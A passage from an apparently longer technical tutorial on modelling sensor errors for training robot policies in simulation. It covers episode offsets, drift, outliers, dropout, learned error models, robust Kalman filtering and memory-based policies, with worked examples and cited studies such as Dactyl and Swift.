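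Outliers inflate the standard deviation that the engineer uses to look for them, which can make them harder to detect. A safer estimate of the normal spread is 1.48 times the median absolute error. For the heavy-tailed thermometer in the first section, the ordinary standard deviation is about 1, while this estimate is about 0.5. Detecting rare outliers also requires long logs. If a fault affects one reading in 1,000 at random, a log of 1,000 readings has a 37% chance of containing no faulty readings.

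When there are several sensors, the engineer calculates the correlation between their errors at the same step. Counting how often they fail together is also useful, because sensors whose noise is independent in normal operation can still share a power supply. A plot of error against speed can reveal a delay, because a delay causes error only while the object is moving.

| Finding in the log | Corruption model |
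|---|---|
| Same mean in every run | None needed after subtracting the mean |
| Mean changes between runs | Offset drawn once per episode |
| Correlation between successive errors | Drift or random walk |
| Too many large errors | Gaussian mixture or Student-t distribution |
| Correlation between sensors | Shared offsets, or noise with a full covariance matrix |
| Missing or repeated readings | Dropout or freezing |
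| Error depends on position or speed | Delay, or a model learned from recordings |
| None of these | White Gaussian noise |

### Offsets that last an episode

The simplest addition to white noise is a constant offset:

vₜ = b + εₜ, with b ~ N(0, σ_b²) and εₜ ~ N(0, σ_w²)

The simulator draws b once per episode and εₜ at every step, so the engineer has to choose two standard deviations, σ_b for b and σ_w for εₜ, instead of one. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker et al., 2018) used this model to train Dactyl, OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand, to turn a block to a requested orientation. For the block's position, σ_b was 5 mm and σ_w was 1 mm, so the offset accounted for 96% of the variance. For the fingertips, the values were 1 mm and 2 mm, so the offset accounted for 20%.

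The team avoided some sensor errors by withholding readings from the policy. The hand's fingertip touch sensors measure the pressure of a fluid, which also depends on the weather, the temperature and the shape of the contact. The researchers thought this would be difficult to simulate, so they gave the policy no touch readings. They also left out joint angles, because the joint sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate.

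To test whether the observation noise had helped, the researchers trained another policy without it. They then counted how many times in a row each policy could turn a real block, up to 50. The table gives the median of ten attempts.

| Source of the block's position | Trained with observation noise | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 13 | 8.5 |
| Cameras | 11.5 | 3.5 |

The noise seems to have mattered more with cameras, which is plausible because motion capture was already very accurate. The camera system's position error averaged 9.3 mm on real images, although part of that came from imperfectly placed markers and late readings in the reference measurements. The evidence is only suggestive, because attempts with the better camera policy ranged from 1 turn to 46, and a standard rank test on the two sets of camera results gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers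 also removed the offset and the per-step noise together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

Later projects adopted the same model. *Isaac Gym* (2021), a simulator for training many robots in parallel, reproduced the hand task with both kinds of noise. *DeXtreme* (2022), a project on turning a cube with a real robot hand, varied the amount of noise between simulated environments and left some noise-free. It describes this as important because no artificial noise is added to the real hand's readings. Practice still varies widely. In *UniLab* (2026), a framework for robot learning, one task trains a hand to rotate a ball with all randomization switched off, including joint noise, while another trains a hand with touch sensors to rotate a cylinder under many kinds of randomization.

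### Drift and shared errors

An offset can also change during an episode. In a random walk, it takes a small random step each time:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + ηₜ, with ηₜ ~ N(0, q²)

After t steps, the offset has typically moved by q√t. With q = 0.01 cm, that is about 0.3 cm after 1,000 steps and 3 cm after 100,000, so a value that suits short episodes may produce unrealistically large drift in long ones. If the real sensor's drift stays within limits, the engineer can multiply bₜ by a constant ρ below 1 at each step, as in the drift model from the first section. The offset's standard deviation then settles at σ_b = q/√(1 − ρ²). To keep the drift the same when the simulator's time step Δt changes, the engineer has to set ρ = e^(−Δt/τ) and q = σ_b√(1 − ρ²), where τ is how long, in seconds, an error typically lasts.

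Errors can also be shared between readings. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot used at ETH Zurich, to walk with a height map built from laser scanners or depth cameras. The policy received 52 heights around each foot. In training, each height had an error of the form

e_point + e_foot + w + e_outlier

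The simulator redrew e_point for every point at every step. It also redrew e_foot at every step, but used the same value for all 52 points around a foot. For each foot, w stayed constant throughout an episode, and e_outlier was an occasional large error. A policy that averaged the 52 heights would reduce the effect of e_point by a factor of about seven but would not reduce e_foot or w.

Miki and colleagues also varied the size of these errors. Usually, 60% of training used noise typical of a good map, 30% used large offsets around each foot, and 10% used so much noise that the map was useless. They also offset patches of ground to imitate vegetation and deep snow, where the visible surface is higher than the one that supports the foot.

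The large offsets in this noise model partly represent drift in the robot's estimate of its own position. Real drift persists, but e_foot changes at every step, so a policy with memory could average some of it out. This condition may therefore be milder than the fault it represents. The robot never fell during its outdoor and underground trials, including a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike. However, the researchers compared different networks but not different noise models, so the hike is not evidence of which error terms were necessary.

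### Outliers and lost readings

A Gaussian mixture adds occasional large errors:

vₜ ~ (1 − p)·N(0, σ²) + p·N(0, s²)

Here p is the share of outliers and s is their standard deviation. Engineers can estimate both fairly directly from a log that contains enough outliers. The Student-t distribution has a scale R and a number ν, and its tails are heavier when ν is smaller. To draw an error from it, a simulator first draws a positive random number g from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2/ν, then draws a Gaussian error with variance R/g, so a small g makes a large error more likely.

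A Student-t distribution with squared scale R and ν degrees of freedom has variance Rν/(ν − 2) when ν is greater than 2, so R can greatly understate the variance when ν is close to 2. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, used ν = 2.01 to test filters that track a moving object, which made the variance 201R. With this distribution, nearly 4% of errors exceed 5√R in magnitude, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian of variance R.

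Their second test simulated a different fault, one that a software bug might cause. In 5% of readings, the simulator doubled the object's true position before adding ordinary noise. The resulting error grows with the object's distance from the origin, which a mixture with a fixed s cannot reproduce.

For lost readings, Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, use

õₜ = mₜoₜ + (1 − mₜ)·0

where oₜ is the true observation and mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the simulator draws each step independently, this single parameter fixes the length of outages as well as their frequency. At p = 0.5, the average outage lasts two steps, and only one in 512 lasts ten or more. Longer outages need separate probabilities of failure and recovery, as in the dropout study of walking robots in the previous section. To lose 5% of readings in outages that average 20 steps, the engineer would let a working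 sensor fail with probability 0.0026 at each step and a failed one recover with probability 0.05.

Dactyl's simulator also included longer losses of marker data. With a probability of 0.2 per second, it hid fingertip markers for one second, or about 12 decisions by the policy. When another finger or the block came too close to a marker, the simulator repeated that marker's last position. This second kind of loss depends on how the hand moves, so a policy can learn to avoid it.

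All these models still generate errors from random numbers rather than real recordings, so they can miss patterns like the spikes on Qantas flight 72. An engineer who has recordings of such a fault can insert them into the simulator.

### Errors learned from real flights

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, learned their error model from recordings. Their drone, Swift, estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. The team flew it around the race track with a policy that received its position from motion capture, and recorded the drone's own estimates. Comparing these estimates with the motion-capture positions showed where on the track they were wrong and by how much.

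They modelled these differences with a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution for the error at every state x of the drone. Nearby states have similar errors. A common choice for the covariance between the errors at x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²))

where s is the typical size of the error and ℓ is the distance over which it stays similar. The errors still have a bell-shaped distribution at each state. Unlike white noise, however, they can be consistently positive in one bend and negative in the next. The team added this model to the simulator, along with a separate one for errors in the simulated physics, and trained the policy further.

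Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Kaufmann and colleagues say the recorded error models were central to the transfer from simulation to the real drone. The wins alone don't show how much the sensor model contributed compared with the physics model or the rest of the system.

Swift's policy also learned to improve its own readings by keeping the next gate in the camera's view. Training rewarded this because seeing the gates helped the drone correct its position estimate. A policy cannot learn this from white noise, because the noise is the same size wherever the drone looks.

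The recordings cover only one drone, one track and one set of conditions. If the lighting or the appearance of the track changes, Swift's perception system can fail. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training it on more varied conditions, which would require more recordings. If a new policy flies very differently from the one that collected the data, the recordings may contain few examples of the errors the new policy will meet, so an engineer should repeat the measurements.

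### Filters that give surprising readings less weight

A better noise model prepares a policy before deployment, while a robust filter can reduce the effect of outliers as they arrive. John Masreliez published such a filter as early as 1975. Unlike in an ordinary Kalman filter, its calculated uncertainty depends on the readings.

Duran-Martin and colleagues change only one number in the Kalman update. They divide the reading's error variance R by a squared weight W², which falls as the reading gets further from the prediction:

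W² = 1/(1 + (y − ŷ)²/c²)

Here y is the reading, ŷ is the prediction and c is a threshold that the designer chooses. Take the water tank from the second section, with a predicted level of 10 cm and a variance of 4, but suppose the sensor, whose error variance is supposed to be 1, now reads 30 cm. The ordinary filter has a gain of 0.8 and moves its estimate to 26 cm. With c = 4, the weighted filter calculates

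W² = 1/(1 + 20²/4²) = 1/26
R/W² = 26
K = 4/(4 + 26) = 0.133
estimate = 10 + 0.133 × 20 = 12.7

The weighted filter's calculated variance is 3.5, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary filter, which also reflects how little this reading contributed to the estimate. An even larger error would have less effect, and a reading of 1,000 cm would move the estimate by less than a millimetre. The maximum shift is 3.6 cm, for a reading about 9 cm from the prediction, and this maximum grows in proportion to c.

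This protection makes the filter less accurate when the sensor is working properly. If the reading errors are Gaussian with variance 1, the weighted filter's mean squared error after this update averages about 0.90 instead of 0.80, because it discounts some good readings that are far from the prediction. A larger c reduces this loss of accuracy but lets larger errors through.

A simpler rule ignores any reading more than c√R from the prediction and uses the rest normally. It is easy to set c too low, because √R doesn't include the prediction's own uncertainty. In the tank, the prediction has a variance of 4 and the sensor noise has a variance of 1, so the difference between a healthy reading and the prediction has a variance of 5. With c = 4, the filter would ignore about 7% of healthy readings.

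In Duran-Martin and colleagues' 500 simulated runs, both kinds of weighting tracked the object better than the ordinary Kalman filter under Student-t errors, while two earlier robust filters did little better than the ordinary one. When measured positions were occasionally doubled, only one of the two earlier filters succeeded. The new filters ran about as fast as the ordinary one, and the earlier ones took up to five times as long. The team chose c by minimising the error against the true positions in the first run, so an engineer without a reference instrument would have to choose it some other way.

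### Memory and rejecting sensors

A policy with memory can learn a similar defence without an explicit formula. On the real Dactyl hand, such a policy achieved a median of 13 successful turns, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two versions without memory, which often got stuck. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran these tests at different times, and repairs could change the hand. Memory also helped with more than sensor noise. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the network's internal state correctly predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

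Miki and colleagues combined memory with a gate. Their network first forms a provisional belief from the robot's joint and body sensors, the height map and its memory. It uses that belief to calculate a number between 0 and 1 for each feature of the map, then multiplies the feature by that number. When the map seems unreliable, the network can set these numbers close to zero and rely on the other sensors.

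The researchers tested this by putting a foam block in the robot's path. The map showed a solid step, so the robot prepared to stand on it. When its foot sank, the network lowered its estimate of the ground and kept the lower value after the foot left the block. With its sensors covered, the robot still climbed two steps, although it bumped into the first and landed hard on the way down. The map is still worth keeping, because an earlier controller without one walked at half the speed on flat ground.

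The gate helped modestly, and removing it did less harm than removing the memory. Miki and colleagues measured the squared difference between the policy's actions and those of a teacher that knew the true terrain. On standard stairs, the difference was 0.85 with the gate and 0.96 without it when the map had small errors, and 1.39 with the gate and 1.44 without it when the errors were large.

Memory also helps when all the sensors drop out together. Noronha and Liang trained a network on expert demonstrations to reconstruct observations from its memory, then trained policies that used this memory to control simulated robot arms. With half the observations missing, the policies kept 65% to 80% of their peak performance, compared with 10% to 30% for other designs. Some of those designs also had memory, so the separate training may have mattered as much as the memory.

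Another option is to switch off a suspect sensor. Zollicoffer and colleagues, whose driving agent the previous section described, measure surprise as ∫ q ln(q/p), where p is the agent's distribution for the present situation based only on its past, and q also uses the latest readings. This is the same kind of difference as in the maximum-entropy proof. If surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for the set of sensors that minimizes it. Trying every set would take 63 calculations for six sensors and over a million for twenty, so the researchers use a faster search, which they found performed about as well. An agent with only one camera can ignore a suspect image and use its own prediction for that step.

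A sensor can cause little surprise and still be useless, because one that carries no information wouldn't change an ideal agent's beliefs and so would cause no surprise. The method therefore lets the designer list sensors that the agent must always keep. The method also offers little protection against slow drift, because each new reading differs only slightly from a prediction based on the previous ones.

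### True jumps

The most serious danger of these defences is that a surprising reading may be correct. Suppose someone pours water into the tank and the level really does rise from 10 cm to 30 cm. Suppose also that disturbances add 3.2 to the variance before each new reading, which keeps the ordinary filter's prediction variance at 4. If every reading is now exactly 30, the estimates are:

| Reading after the jump | Ordinary filter | Weighted filter, c = 4 | Ignores readings more than 4 cm away |
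|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | 12.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 29.2 | 17.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 22.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 10 |

The weighted filter eventually recovers because its calculated uncertainty grows while it discounts the readings. The filter with a fixed cut-off never recovers because every correct reading is 20 cm from its prediction. Duran-Martin and colleagues list sudden changes in the true state as a limitation of their method.

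One remedy is to accept a surprising value if it persists, but a sensor stuck at a wrong value would also pass that test. The time limit can also let a wrong value through. The computers on Qantas flight 72 ignored a suspicious angle for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next one. A second sensor that fails for different reasons provides better evidence, if the machine has one. For a camera-based agent, a true jump might be a pedestrian stepping into the road, so a designer who wants the agent to ignore strange images also needs to test that it still responds to unexpected events like this.

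### Training time, performance and unknown parameters

Preparing for more variation takes more training. Dactyl needed about three years of simulated experience to learn its task without randomization and about 100 years with all of it. On OpenAI's computers, that meant 50 hours instead of an hour and a half. Most of the training time went into coping with varied physics, and observation noise added little. In *Isaac Gym*, a version without randomization also learned fastest, but it used different inputs and a different network, so the result doesn't show how much noise alone slows learning.

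Randomization can also make a policy worse when its sensors are good. The drone policy that trained with a metre of noise almost always failed with perfect readings. But the box-pushing policy of Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues, which trained with less noise, almost always succeeded with perfect readings.

Even in a Kalman filter, overestimating the noise can do more harm than underestimating it. In the tank example, where the true variances are 4 for the prediction and 1 for the sensor, the correct gain gives a mean squared error of 0.80. If the designer assumes that σ is twice its true value, the gain falls to 0.5 and the error rises to 1.25. Assuming half the true value raises the error only to 0.90.

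Richer models also have parameters that are hard to measure. If 1% of readings are outliers, a log of 1,000 readings contains about ten, so the estimated outlier rate is uncertain by about a third. For 17 sensors, white noise with a common σ has one parameter, while a full covariance matrix has 153. Duran-Martin and colleagues' filter assumes that the designer already knows the normal error variance and the variance of the disturbances.

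Some of this uncertainty is harmless. In a log of 100 readings, drift with ρ = 0.999 looks almost the same as a constant offset, because the first and last errors still have a correlation of 0.9. If episodes are also 100 steps long, training with either model will produce nearly the same policy. Where the difference matters, the engineer can draw new values for the uncertain parameters in each episode from a range consistent with the log. The range should not be much wider than the evidence requires, because training on implausible errors may make the policy too cautious.

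### When plain Gaussian noise is the sensible choice

Plain Gaussian noise is a sensible model if the residuals pass the checks over at least the length of an episode, or if they fail but the remaining errors are too small to matter. For example, an offset of 0.1 cm is easy to detect with a good reference but did no measurable harm to the box-pushing policy, so modelling it more accurately would take work without improving the result.

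Gaussian noise is also a reasonable first step when no recordings exist, if the engineer chooses σ separately for each sensor and treats each value as provisional. Even recent policies can be fragile enough for a simple noise model to be useful. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robot policies by changing one thing in the middle of a simulated task, then comparing each run with an unchanged one that had the same actions up to that moment. Changes to the camera or sensors lowered success rates by 13 to 50 percentage points. The success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when sensor noise began partway through. The study didn't test whether training with noise would have prevented this, but a developer could find out with very little code before building a more complicated noise model.

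If people mount or calibrate the sensor by hand, an offset for each episode is usually the first addition worth making. It adds only one parameter, and an engineer can estimate a plausible range by remounting the sensor several times. Outliers and outages are worth modeling separately when they appear in the log, or when a single failure would be too serious to wait for one to appear there.
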